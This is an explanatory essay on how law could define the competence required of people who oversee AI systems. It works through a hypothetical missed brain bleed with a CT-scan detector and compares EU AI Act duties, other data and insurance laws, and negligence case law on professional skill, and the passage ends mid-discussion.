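# How law could define adequate competence for people overseeing AI systems

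## Who oversees AI systems and how law can judge them

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means assigning people to monitor an AI system and to correct or stop it when its output is wrong. Legislators have adopted it as a safeguard for systems whose mistakes can injure people or deprive them of their rights, and some also require the overseers to be competent. The European Union's AI Act includes such a requirement, but it does not specify how competent overseers must be or how to test them. Courts have long judged the skill of doctors and other professionals, but it is less clear how far their methods apply to a person whose job is to check a machine.

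### A missed bleed on the night shift

In a hypothetical case, a hospital buys an AI system to look for bleeding in head CT scans. At three in the morning, a patient comes in after a fall. The scan shows an acute subdural haemorrhage, a three-millimetre layer of fresh blood beneath the brain's outer lining. The software does not flag it. The radiologist on duty, who must confirm or override the software's result, looks through the images, confirms it and signs the report. The patient goes home and returns two days later with permanent brain damage. The supplier's instructions had warned that the system misses some bleeds and that a radiologist must read every scan in full.

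What standard determines whether the radiologist was competent? Was the hospital right to assign the radiologist to the job? Does the supplier's warning change who is responsible for the harm?

The scenario is invented, but its elements are common. In November 2025 the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, cleared a tool called Scaida BrainCT-ICH after its maker had tested it on 294 past scans (FDA, 2025). The software found 86.7% of the 188 bleeds and missed about 25. The clearance allows hospitals to use it to alert radiologists to suspicious scans, but not to diagnose. Scans without a flag go through the usual reading, and radiologists who receive an alert remain responsible for viewing the full images.

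People and software tend to miss different bleeds, which is the main practical reason for using both. In the multicentre study *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, radiologists diagnosed all 45 bleeds that the software missed, and the software detected all 12 that the radiologists missed. Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, compared a commercial system with the on-call residents (doctors still training as radiologists) at Geneva University Hospitals. Across 2,153 emergency scans, the residents found 96.4% of the 331 bleeds and the software found 84%, but six were missed by both.

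The Geneva figures also include cases close to the scenario's. Of the software's 53 misses, 19 were acute subdural bleeds between two and five millimetres thick. The residents missed only three acute subdurals, one of which the software had flagged, so they must have caught 17 of the 19. That makes the night radiologist's miss look unusual, but the Geneva residents never saw the software's results. Their score therefore doesn't show how well they would have read the same scans with a clean result already on the screen.

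There is also no agreed figure for how well an on-call reader performs. At a Stockholm emergency hospital, Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, found that the first reader, typically a resident, caught 86.4% of bleeds, and the board-certified radiologist who reread the scan within a few days caught 95.5%. Part of the gap between the two cities may come from how the researchers counted. The Geneva team treated the senior radiologist's final report as correct. The Stockholm team rechecked the images whenever any reader or any of three AI systems had reported a possible bleed, and found eight bleeds that both radiologists had missed. An expert witness who calls the night radiologist's performance substandard will have to choose a benchmark, and the choice could decide the matter.

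### Provider, deployer and overseer

The European Commission's *Article 3* page for the AI Act defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority in the course of professional activity. In the scenario, the supplier is therefore the provider and the hospital is the deployer. Instructions for use are the information the provider gives the deployer about the system's purpose and proper use. An organisation's role depends on what it does, so a hospital that builds its own bleed detector and puts it into service under its own name is both provider and deployer.

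Article 3 does not define the overseer, the person assigned to watch an AI system's operation and to accept, override or stop it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework by Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), assignment is essential to being an overseer. Somebody has to designate the overseer, train them and give them a place in the organisation. Overseeing is a role that one person can combine with others. In the framework's worked example, the detection of bleeding on head scans, a radiologist who reads scans with the help of the software is its user, and becomes its overseer when they notice a wrong result and override it.

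Other people may oversee the same system less directly. In the worked example, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a change in the model's accuracy over time. These roles matter when assigning blame, because the night radiologist had only one scan to go on, whereas a colleague who audits a month of scans could notice that the software keeps missing thin subdural bleeds. An inquiry that considers only the radiologist who signed the report will miss that this colleague could share the blame, or the hospital could if it never appointed an auditor.

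Combining the roles can also create conflicts when the overseer makes decisions with the system's help, as Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. Their example is a personnel manager who must pick the strongest candidates and also guard against unfairness in the ranking. Similarly, a radiologist may have to clear a queue of scans while staying sceptical of the tool that helps sort it.

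### Competence, authority, time and support

Competence is the knowledge and skill needed to do the oversight task. In the scenario, the radiologist must at least be able to read a head scan and know how this software tends to fail. A certificate in radiology is evidence only of the ability to read the scan.

Competence does not guarantee effective oversight. Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions for effective oversight: the overseer can affect the outcome, knows enough about the situation, is in control of their own actions (awake and attentive, for instance) and wants to reduce the risk. They deliberately leave competence off the list. A competent person is more likely to meet the conditions but may still fail one for reasons unrelated to skill.

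If the radiologist could not have recognised a thin subdural bleed on any night, they lacked competence. If they suspected a bleed, but the hospital's rules let only a senior colleague overturn the software's result and nobody senior answered the phone, they lacked authority. If they had twelve scans waiting and a minute for each, they lacked time. If the hospital had filed the supplier's instructions in its purchasing office, so that the radiologist never learned which bleeds the software misses, they lacked support. The patient suffers the same injury in each case, but the radiologist's skill is the problem only in the first, and even then somebody at the hospital put them on the rota.

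Gaube and colleagues use slightly different categories, grouping authority with skill under the overseer's capability to act, and effort with time under the feasibility of acting. That may suit people who design oversight, but for assigning responsibility it seems better to keep authority and skill separate, because the hospital grants authority and can withhold it. A legal standard that examined only the overseer's skill would also make it easier to set up structures that, in Gaube and colleagues' words, "give humans the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm".

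### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. It can lead people to act on wrong advice or, as perhaps in the scenario, to overlook something because the machine did not point it out. The framework paper *MDEF-AI* proposes the name "AI omission trust" for a closely related habit, in which clinicians take the absence of an alert as positive evidence that the patient is safe, whether or not they know how often the system misses things.

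The habit is hard to break because it is partly reasonable. The weakest of the three systems in the Stockholm data missed almost four bleeds in ten. But because only 4.5% of scans showed a bleed, the chance of one in a scan the system had not flagged was just 1.8% (68 of 3,689 scans). Few radiologists working with that system would stay suspicious for long. Sterz and colleagues note that over-reliance is especially likely with dependable systems, since it is rational to turn one's attention elsewhere, and that a long run without bad consequences can lead to what psychologists call learned carelessness. Seniority is only a partial defence. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which wrong suggestions misled even very experienced readers of mammograms.

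*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) lists tiredness, workload, training, task difficulty and interface design among the likely causes of automation bias. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, while the deployer controls the workload and much of the training. The person on shift controls very little beyond their own conscientiousness, so it would be a mistake to treat automation bias simply as a personal failing.

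The bias is also hard to prove afterwards because, as Laux and Ruschemeier observe, a single decision will rarely show it. The night radiologist may have missed the bleed because the software did not flag it, or because thin bleeds are hard to see. Residents in Geneva missed a few without seeing any software result. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who review the working conditions, for example by checking time stamps for signs of inattention.

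They also warn against overcorrection, in which overseers learn to discount the machine even when it is right. The right amount of distrust depends on the tool. In the multicentre study, the software wrongly flagged 12.65% of scans without a bleed, against 0.17% for the radiologists, so an overseer of that product would have had to overrule it often to do the job well. A radiologist's override rate therefore reveals little about competence unless the software's error rate is also known.

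### Rules in advance and liability after harm

Legislators and regulators can act before anyone gets hurt. They can decide which systems a provider may sell, what the instructions must contain and what sort of person a deployer may assign to oversee a system. A regulator can then inspect, refuse approval or impose a fine. The US rule for software that prioritises scans, for example, requires labelling that covers the intended users, their training and the situations in which the device may fail (reproduced in FindLaw, 2025). But such rules have to cover every hospital, so the people drafting them cannot account for local conditions such as the length of the queue on a particular night.

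Liability, by contrast, applies after the harm, when a court decides whether anyone must compensate the patient. The court can look closely at what this radiologist should have done with this software on this night. But chance plays a large part in which cases it sees, because courts hear only the disputes that someone brings. They often hear them years later, when everyone involved already knows that the bleed was there. A judgment about one scan may also give little guidance to a hospital drawing up next month's rota.

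The two methods overlap in practice. A court may treat a broken rule as evidence of carelessness, and a defendant who followed the rules will usually have a stronger defence, though not always a complete one. The prospect of a lawsuit also affects what hospitals and suppliers do before any harm occurs.

### Negligence and defective products

The patient's most obvious claim is in negligence, the branch of law that deals with harm caused by carelessness. The patient has to prove four elements, ordinarily by showing that each is more likely than not.

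Duty means the defendant owed the claimant reasonable care. The radiologist clearly owes it to the patient whose scan they read, and the hospital has its own duties, such as choosing carefully who works the night shift.

Breach means that the defendant fell below the standard of care, the level of care and skill that a court requires. Most of the argument about competence is about breach. If a radiologist misses a bleed, the patient must show that the reading was worse than the standard allows, because even good radiologists miss some bleeds.

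To prove that the breach caused the injury, the patient has to show that a proper reading would have revealed the bleed and that earlier treatment would have prevented the brain damage. The Geneva count of 17 out of 19 would help show only the first.

Damage means actual harm. If the blood had cleared by itself and left the patient well, the patient would ordinarily have no claim, however careless the reading was.

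The patient might also argue, in a claim against the supplier, that the software was a defective product, although American courts have mostly hesitated to treat clinical software as a product. Lawyers distinguish three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's design, as when the hospital receives a corrupted copy that skips some of the images. A design defect is present in every copy, for example because the developers trained the model on too few thin bleeds or set its threshold for raising a flag too high. A warning defect is a fault in the information supplied with the product, such as instructions that leave out a known weakness or make it hard to find.

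Some real warnings are much more helpful than others. For Brainomix 360 Triage Stroke, which flags suspected bleeds and blocked arteries, the documents behind an August 2025 clearance by the FDA (2025) exclude patients who had neurosurgery within the previous six weeks and scans that show tumours or shunts. They also caution that an artery may be blocked even if the system gives no alert. A radiologist can act on instructions like these. The warning in the scenario, that the system misses some bleeds, would be true of all the commercial systems tested in Stockholm and Geneva. Pedrini and colleagues were more precise. They found that the thin subdural bleeds the software missed lay mainly along the folds of membrane that divide the brain, which would tell a radiologist where to look again.

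## What legislation now requires of overseers

The EU's AI Act describes the overseer's task in more detail than most other laws, but the duties that matter most here, which cover high-risk systems, do not apply yet. Annex I of the Act lists product-safety laws, including the one on medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale. Annex III lists sensitive uses that also make a system high-risk, such as screening job applicants. If the hospital in the scenario were in the EU, its bleed detector would almost certainly be high-risk under Annex I.

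Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on Annex III systems, published on 19 May 2026, adding a human overseer does not stop a system from being high-risk. For example, an employer's high-risk ranking tool remains high-risk even if a manager approves every result. According to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026), the Commission reasoned that human involvement cannot change the provider's intended purpose for the system.

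### What the provider must make possible

Article 14 carries the title "Human oversight", yet most of its duties fall on the provider. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively, and must supply it in a form that enables overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". They appear as points (a) to (e) of Article 14(4) in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's mark-up of the current text:

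- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice when it behaves abnormally;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation, or halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

The first three points mainly require knowledge, while the other two depend at least as much on authority and the interface. For the night radiologist, point (a) would include knowing that the software tends to miss thin subdural bleeds, and point (d) would include being free to report a bleed the software had not flagged. Point (e) would hardly help, because stopping the software does not catch a bleed in a scan it has already passed.

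Point (b) of Article 14(4) requires the provider only to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, not to show that they resist it. A radiologist can know all about automation bias and still skim a scan because the screen shows no flag. None of the five points sets a required level of competence. "Properly understand" and "correctly interpret" imply that an overseer can get things wrong, but the article sets no limit on how often.

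A provider could also satisfy all five points and the hospital could still give the system to somebody with no training. Article 14(3) lets the provider build oversight measures into the product, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The more measures the provider leaves to the deployer, the more oversight depends on the instructions for use.

Article 13 requires those instructions to state the accuracy that the provider found in testing and that deployers can expect, the metrics used, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must cover performance on particular groups of people. They must also describe the oversight measures, including any technical aids for interpreting the output. The warning in the scenario, that the software misses some bleeds, would not be enough because it contains no accuracy figure.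 A supplier that knew its software was weak on thin subdural bleeds would also have to tell the hospital.

The instructions must be comprehensible to deployers, but this does not ensure that they reach overseers. Article 13's list of what the instructions must contain has no separate item for the qualifications an overseer needs, whereas the US rule for triage software requires labelling that describes the intended users and their training. A provider may include qualifications among the oversight measures it expects of the deployer, but the Act does not expressly require this.

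### Two people for a biometric match

The Act sets a minimum number of checkers only for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The system's logs must identify those people.

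EU or national lawmakers can waive the double check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. This exception is large because police and border agencies are obvious users of the technology.

Article 14(5) requires two people to check a match separately, and the second check adds less if they don't. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one false match in a hundred. If the second checker can see the first one's answer and tends to go along with it, the figure will be much closer to one in ten. The machine's original match may also sway both checkers, however carefully the deployer keeps them apart. Article 14(5) therefore gives some protection against one person's lapse, but it sets no level of competence for either checker.

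### The deployer's duty to assign competent people

For most high-risk systems, the rule on who may act as an overseer is one sentence in Article 26(2), which requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It lists competence and training separately, so a course certificate should not be enough by itself. It does not list time, but a hospital that allows overseers only a minute per scan might not be providing the necessary support.

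The "necessary" competence in Article 26(2) is most naturally read as what an overseer needs to achieve the aim in Article 14(2), which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. On that reading, the required competence rises with the danger and with the software's weaknesses. But the Act does not specify how much risk may remain, so it does not set a pass mark. The first readers in Stockholm caught fewer bleeds than the board-certified radiologists, and a hospital cannot determine from Article 26(2) whether their rate would be good enough for a night shift.

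It is also unclear which skill a pass mark should apply to. A radiologist who is average overall but unusually good at finding the thin bleeds that this product misses could be a better choice to oversee it than a colleague with a higher overall score.

The hospital makes the first judgement on all this. Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when carrying out the oversight measures the provider has indicated. Article 26 does not oblige the hospital to test its overseers, record why it considered them competent or reassess them after a software update. The hospital must keep any automatic system logs it controls for at least six months, and these may help an inspector reconstruct a night shift, but they will not show what the radiologist knew.

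Authorities can still fine a deployer that violates Article 26 up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a private hospital group with a turnover of €1 billion, the ceiling would be €30 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the ceiling is the lower of the two amounts, so a clinic with a turnover of €10 million could pay at most €300,000. Providers face the same ceilings for breaching their own duties. Each member state decides how far the fines apply to public bodies, so a public hospital may escape them in some countries.

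The hospital, not the radiologist, has to pay these fines. The fines do not compensate the patient, who has to rely on national liability law, including the rules that implement the EU's Product Liability Directive.

### Later dates and a lighter duty on AI literacy

The duties in Articles 13, 14 and 26 were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. Less than a month before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Its preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

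Many systems already on sale may stay outside the rules for longer. If a provider lawfully places a system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk duties apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model, not just the individual copy, so a private hospital could buy an unchanged 2027 model of the bleed detector in 2029 and have no duty under Article 26(2). Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed, as the law firm Orrick also notes in *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Providers of medical AI tend to update their software, so how often the exemption matters will depend on what counts as a significant design change.

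The amending regulation also lets the Commission limit some AI Act duties for Annex I products where sectoral law already protects people equally well. This power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. The Commission could therefore reduce a medical software provider's duties under Articles 13 and 14, but not the hospital's duty under Article 26.

The change most obviously relevant to competence is to Article 4, on AI literacy, which is roughly the knowledge and skills people need to use AI in an informed way. Originally, all providers and deployers had to take measures to ensure, to their best extent, that staff had a sufficient level of it. Since 27 July 2026 they have only had to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", taking into account people's existing knowledge and the setting in which they use the system. Under a new sentence, they need not "guarantee any specific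 level of AI literacy of any individual". The European Parliament and Council justified the change by citing the burden on businesses, particularly small ones, and doubts that a strict duty would suit every type of provider and deployer.

Unlike Article 26, Article 4 already applies. Breaches of Article 4 are not on the list of those that carry fines of up to €15 million, although member states can set their own penalties. Until the end of 2027, Article 4 is the only part of the AI Act that obliges deployers to do anything about their overseers' knowledge, and it expressly requires no particular level of knowledge.

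### Is competence a duty of effort or of result?

Lawyers distinguish between a duty of effort, which a party meets by taking suitable steps, and a duty of result, which it meets only by achieving the required outcome. Article 4 is now plainly a duty of effort. The wording of Article 26(2) mostly supports reading it as a duty of result.

Under Article 26(2), the hospital must assign people who have the necessary competence; trying to make them competent is not enough. Article 26(1) requires deployers to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to follow the instructions for use, but the drafters did not repeat this language of effort in Article 26(2). The new disclaimer about individual levels covers only the literacy duty in Article 4. Osborne Clarke's mark-up shows no change to Article 26(2), although legislators could have amended any part of the Act.

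A radiologist could take a good hospital course on the bleed detector and still believe that no flag means no bleed. If the hospital knows this radiologist is mistaken and assigns them the night shift anyway, it has probably complied with Article 4 but has not complied with Article 26(2).

The relaxation of Article 4 does not seem to prevent Article 26(2) from requiring overseers to have an adequate level of AI literacy. The hospital's lawyers might argue that it does, because recital 91 in the Act's preamble describes such literacy as part of the competence overseers need, and no deployer has to guarantee a level of literacy. But the recital is specifically about people who oversee high-risk systems, and it still calls for an adequate level. The reasons for relaxing Article 4 concerned a duty that covered every business using AI, even a small shop with a chatbot.

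A better objection is that nobody has defined the result. Article 26(2) covers only whom the hospital assigns, so the missed bleed in the scenario does not prove a breach. Without an agreed level or test of competence, an inspector would have to judge it from how the hospital chose, trained and supervised its staff, which is largely evidence of effort. An authority also considers the hospital's organisational measures, and whether it acted negligently, when setting the fine.

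Article 26(2) looks like a duty of result, but in practice it may work as a duty to choose overseers carefully. The difference would still matter to a deployer that knew its overseer was not competent, because it could not defend itself by showing that it had sincerely tried to train the overseer. Courts cannot rule on this before the duty starts to apply.

### A draft standard and missing guidelines

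Technical standards are supposed to supply some of the missing detail. European standards bodies write these harmonised standards at the Commission's request. Once a standard appears in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a high-risk system conforming to it meets the corresponding requirements. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By 21 October 2026 they had completed one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the others, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated briefing.

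DIN, Germany's standards body, published the draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, as part of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The public enquiry ran from 7 August to 7 October 2026. The draft costs at least €105.20, but its contents list is public and gives a fair idea of its scope.

The list begins with risk management, including reaction times, overload and the review of oversight assignments. It then divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert and continuous monitoring. Further headings cover measures that deployers implement, awareness of automation bias and testing for it, training material for overseers, and the functions that let them disregard, override or reverse an output. Only one heading mentions competency, and it concerns manual reviewers of remote biometric identification rather than overseers in general.

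The heading on testing for automation bias is promising, but it doesn't specify whether the provider would test the product or the people overseeing it. Testing an interface on volunteers can show whether the product encourages over-reliance, but not whether a particular radiologist would catch a seeded error, which is a known mistake placed among the outputs.

Most of this is work for providers. An annex matches the standard to requirements of the AI Act, and the presumption of conformity applies to the system, not to the hospital's staffing. A deployer would benefit mainly indirectly, through better training material and clearer instructions, which could become useful evidence of what an overseer of a particular product should know. But a hospital could buy a fully compliant bleed detector and still have no assurance that its radiologists were competent under Article 26(2).

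The way standards bodies work has also drawn criticism. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more transparency in how EU standards for AI are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The request matters to deployers and patients because the standards will affect them, but they are less likely than large providers to have staff on the committees that write them.

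Official guidelines would help deployers more directly. Article 96 requires the European Commission to develop guidelines on applying Article 26 but sets no deadline. The Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* promised guidelines on the obligations of providers and deployers during 2026, but there was no sign of a published version by early December. The Commission has moved faster on other guidance. It issued draft classification guidelines in May, followed in July by its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), which concern Article 50, on telling people when they are dealing with AI. It has also sought feedback on a draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment that certain deployers must prepare.

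A deployer that wants to prepare now must therefore build its own standard from the five abilities in Article 14(4), the provider's instructions and any national advice, such as the Spanish regulator's guide.

### Shorter formulas elsewhere

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that rest solely on automated processing. A company could try to avoid the restriction by having an employee click "approve". To prevent this, EU data protection authorities state in their *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling*, revised in 2018, that human oversight must be more than a token gesture. Under the guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

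Assigning an incompetent overseer breaches the AI Act, whereas under the GDPR guidelines an incompetent reviewer means that the decision may count as solely automated and so fall under the restrictions in Article 22. The company therefore has an incentive to prove that the reviewer was competent. Under the guidelines, companies should also record the degree of human involvement when they assess the risks of their data processing, but the guidelines do not explain how to measure a reviewer's competence.

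The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 contains a similar idea. It defines a decision as solely automated if there was no meaningful human involvement in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can make regulations on which kinds of involvement count as meaningful. The statutory test does not mention competence, although it is hard to see how a reviewer who did not understand the case could be meaningfully involved in deciding it.

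California's law is more specific. Since January 2025, Senate Bill 1120 has prohibited health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or a licensed health professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues" may decide that care is not medically necessary. That person must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. An ophthalmologist, for example, would be licensed but might not be competent to judge a request for brain surgery.

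That is probably the clearest of these standards, because a state board has already tested the person's basic qualifications and the statute ties competence to the case at hand. But it requires only medical competence. A doctor could meet it without knowing how the insurer's software tends to go wrong, and would then be poorly equipped to notice a misleading summary of the patient's records. The law also applies only to insurers' coverage decisions, so it would not cover the missed bleed.

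Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required deployers to offer an appeal against adverse decisions in areas such as employment, lending and health care, with human review where technically feasible, but it set no competence standard for the reviewer. Legislators postponed the act from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law on automated decision-making, due to take effect in January 2027.

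The table compares these rules. "Who checks" means the body that can enforce the rule. In most cases, that body will look at an individual's competence only after a complaint or an incident.

| Law | Who must be competent | In what | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Staff and others who use AI on the organisation's behalf, but to no guaranteed level | AI literacy, in light of their background and the context | National authorities, under national penalty rules |
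| AI Act, Article 14(5) | At least two people who verify a biometric match | Not defined beyond "necessary" | National authorities |
| AI Act, Article 26(2) | Each person assigned to oversee a high-risk system | Not defined beyond "necessary" | The deployer first, then national authorities |
| GDPR, Article 22 guidelines | The person who reviews an automated decision | Assessing the relevant data and changing the decision | Data protection authorities and courts |
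| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Nobody expressly, but human involvement must be meaningful | Not stated | The UK data protection regulator and courts |
| California Senate Bill 1120 | The licensed clinician who decides medical necessity | The specific clinical issues in the request | Licensing boards for the licence, and state insurance and managed-care regulators for the insurer |
| Colorado AI Act of 2024, replaced in 2026 | Nobody expressly, but an appeal had to allow human review where feasible | Not stated | The state attorney general |

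## How courts measure the skill of people doing expert work

Most of these laws do not specify how competent a person must be. Courts have long had to fill a similar gap when deciding whether doctors, solicitors and other skilled workers did their jobs well enough. They mainly do this in negligence cases, where they judge how somebody acted on one occasion rather than how skilled that person is overall. An excellent radiologist can therefore be negligent for skimming a scan. But to decide whether a reading was careless, a court needs some idea of how a competent radiologist would have read the scan, and that idea is the closest thing the law has to a general measure of skill.

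### The ordinary skilled practitioner

The standard English courts use comes from the 1957 trial of *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee*. John Bolam, a psychiatric patient, suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy. His doctor had not given him a muscle relaxant, restrained him or warned him of the risk. The medical defence organisation MDDUS recounts in *A responsible body of medical men* that one expert witness, a psychiatrist, called the lack of manual restraint "foolhardy", while several others thought the doctor had acted appropriately.

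The judge told the jury to compare the doctor with an ordinary skilled practitioner, not with a member of the public who has no medical skill. A doctor who follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts as proper is not negligent merely because other doctors would have acted differently. The jury found for the hospital.

The standard of the ordinary practitioner is closer to the minimum that responsible colleagues would accept than to the average, since roughly half of any profession falls below its average. It also applies well beyond medicine. isurv's *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee*, a case summary for surveyors, describes it as the widely accepted test for negligence in all professions.

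The American version is section 299A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of case law. It requires anyone who provides services in a "profession or trade" to use the skill and knowledge that its members in good standing normally have in similar communities, unless the provider claims to have more or less. The word "trade" could matter for AI oversight, because many overseers, such as recruiters who check an AI's ranking of job applicants, do not belong to a licensed profession.

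### The post matters more than the person

Courts mostly ignore a defendant's inexperience. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent and experienced driver. This standard is hard on learners, but a victim's injuries are no less serious because the driver was inexperienced.

The same court applied the principle to a junior hospital doctor in *FB v Princess Alexandra Hospital NHS Trust* (2017). The doctor, working in an emergency department, sent home a one-year-old girl who went on to suffer brain damage from meningitis. She never found out that the girl's eyes had been rolling, which was why the parents had sought help at four in the morning. The trial judge thought that a consultant would have discovered this but that it was too much to expect of a junior. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because taking a patient's history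 is a basic skill for hospital doctors at every level. It compared the doctor with a reasonably competent holder of the same post, without lowering the standard for her inexperience or raising it for her six months in paediatrics.

The hospital therefore cannot lower the standard for the night radiologist by putting a beginner on the rota. If it appoints someone who lacks the skill the post requires, and a patient suffers as a result, it is liable. Article 26(2) of the AI Act gives the deployer a similar responsibility, which applies before anyone is hurt.

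The standard still depends on the task. The trial judge in *FB* had also found that the girl's physical signs were so subtle that recognising them required a more experienced doctor, and the appeal judges did not have to decide whether he was right. A court could expect anyone in the night post to look through the whole scan, but accept that a competent junior might still not recognise a three-millimetre bleed.

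The approach is harder to apply outside hospitals. Lord Justice Jackson observed in *FB* that it works there because hospitals have a clear hierarchy, from consultants down to junior doctors. Overseers of AI rarely work in one, and a job title like "AI reviewer" gives a court little idea of what skill to expect. Jackson also left open whether the standard may be higher under a contract, since a client may have chosen a professional for their experience. A company that sells checks by "senior specialists" might therefore have to provide the seniority it advertised.

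### Asking a senior

A junior who lacks the skill for a task can often meet the standard by asking for help. In *Wilsher v Essex AHA*, a junior doctor monitoring a premature baby's oxygen put a catheter into a vein instead of an artery, then asked a senior registrar to check it. The registrar missed the mistake and later repeated it when replacing the catheter. In 1986 the Court of Appeal held by a majority that the standard of care depends on the doctor's post. It cleared the junior, who had asked for a check, but found the registrar negligent. The House of Lords ordered a retrial in 1988, but only on whether the negligence had caused the baby's blindness.

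*Wilsher* is partly a case about failed oversight, because the liability came from the failure to catch the junior's original error.

Consulting a senior does not excuse a junior who gives the senior the wrong facts. 1COR QMLR's note on *George Andrews v Greater Glasgow Health Board* (2019) describes a Scottish case in which a junior doctor telephoned a consultant, who approved sending a patient home. She later died. The consultant had not received correct information about her condition. The judge held that any reasonably competent hospital doctor would have advised admission, and the telephone call did not excuse the junior.

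The rule would probably have protected the night radiologist if they had been unsure about a faint line on the scan and had described it accurately to a senior colleague. Consulting the software would not count as asking a senior, because its output is what the radiologist is there to check. The rule is also limited in practice, because people call a senior when they have doubts and automation bias works by removing doubts. The radiologist in the scenario apparently saw no reason to call.

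### When courts reject what a profession usually does

*Bolam* gives professions considerable power to set their own standard. The House of Lords limited that power in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), holding that a professional opinion protects a defendant only if it has a logical basis. Where a decision involves weighing risks against benefits, the experts must have considered both and reached a defensible conclusion. In *Bolitho*, a hospital doctor failed to attend a two-year-old boy with breathing difficulties, and he suffered severe brain damage. The hospital argued that she would not have put in a breathing tube even if she had come, and that a responsible doctor could have made that choice. The experts disagreed about whether a responsible doctor could have done so, and the Lords accepted the hospital's expert evidence.

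Judges rarely reject expert opinion on this ground. *Bolitho Test*, a summary by the solicitors Timms Law, mentions two earlier cases the Lords relied on, one about doctors and one about lawyers. In both, the profession had left a gap in its practice and was knowingly taking grave risks.

American courts can hold a business responsible even when it followed the common practice of its industry. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off the Atlantic coast. Their crews would have heard the weather warnings on working radio receivers, but few tug owners supplied radios. Judge Learned Hand still held the owners responsible. He accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but reasoned that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt an available safeguard, and that courts ultimately decide what care is required.

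State courts have generally deferred more to doctors, with one famous exception. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), eye specialists did not test a patient for glaucoma until she was 32, when she had already lost much of her sight. Their profession did not routinely test people under 40, because only about one in 25,000 had the disease. Washington's Supreme Court still found the specialists negligent as a matter of law, since the test was cheap, simple and harmless. The state's legislature tried to undo the ruling in 1975, and few other courts have followed it.

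The American Law Institute, the private body of lawyers that writes the restatements, moved closer to Hand's position in 2024. Its new restatement on medical malpractice defines reasonable care as the "care, skill, and knowledge regarded as competent among similar medical providers" in similar circumstances, as Healthcare Perspectives Blog's *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability* (2025) reports. Customary practice informs this standard but does not determine it, according to *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*, a teaching supplement from UNLV's law school. Juries may therefore override a custom. But a restatement isn't legislation, and Epocrates' *Malpractice* (2025), a summary for clinicians, notes that states may adopt it at different times and to different degrees.

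If most radiologists who use bleed detectors started to skim the scans that the software hadn't flagged, that habit could become a defence under *Bolam*. Under *Bolitho*, a defendant's experts would have to explain why skimming was sensible when the supplier had warned that the software misses bleeds. They might argue that it lets radiologists reach urgent patients sooner. A court should probably want figures for the time saved and the bleeds missed before accepting that argument.

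### Comparing the overseer with a radiologist

To apply these rules to an overseer, a court needs a comparator, an imaginary competent person whose conduct sets the standard. The obvious choice is a competent member of the underlying profession, here a radiologist in the same on-call post. By that standard, the night radiologist would have to read the scan as carefully as if working without the software.

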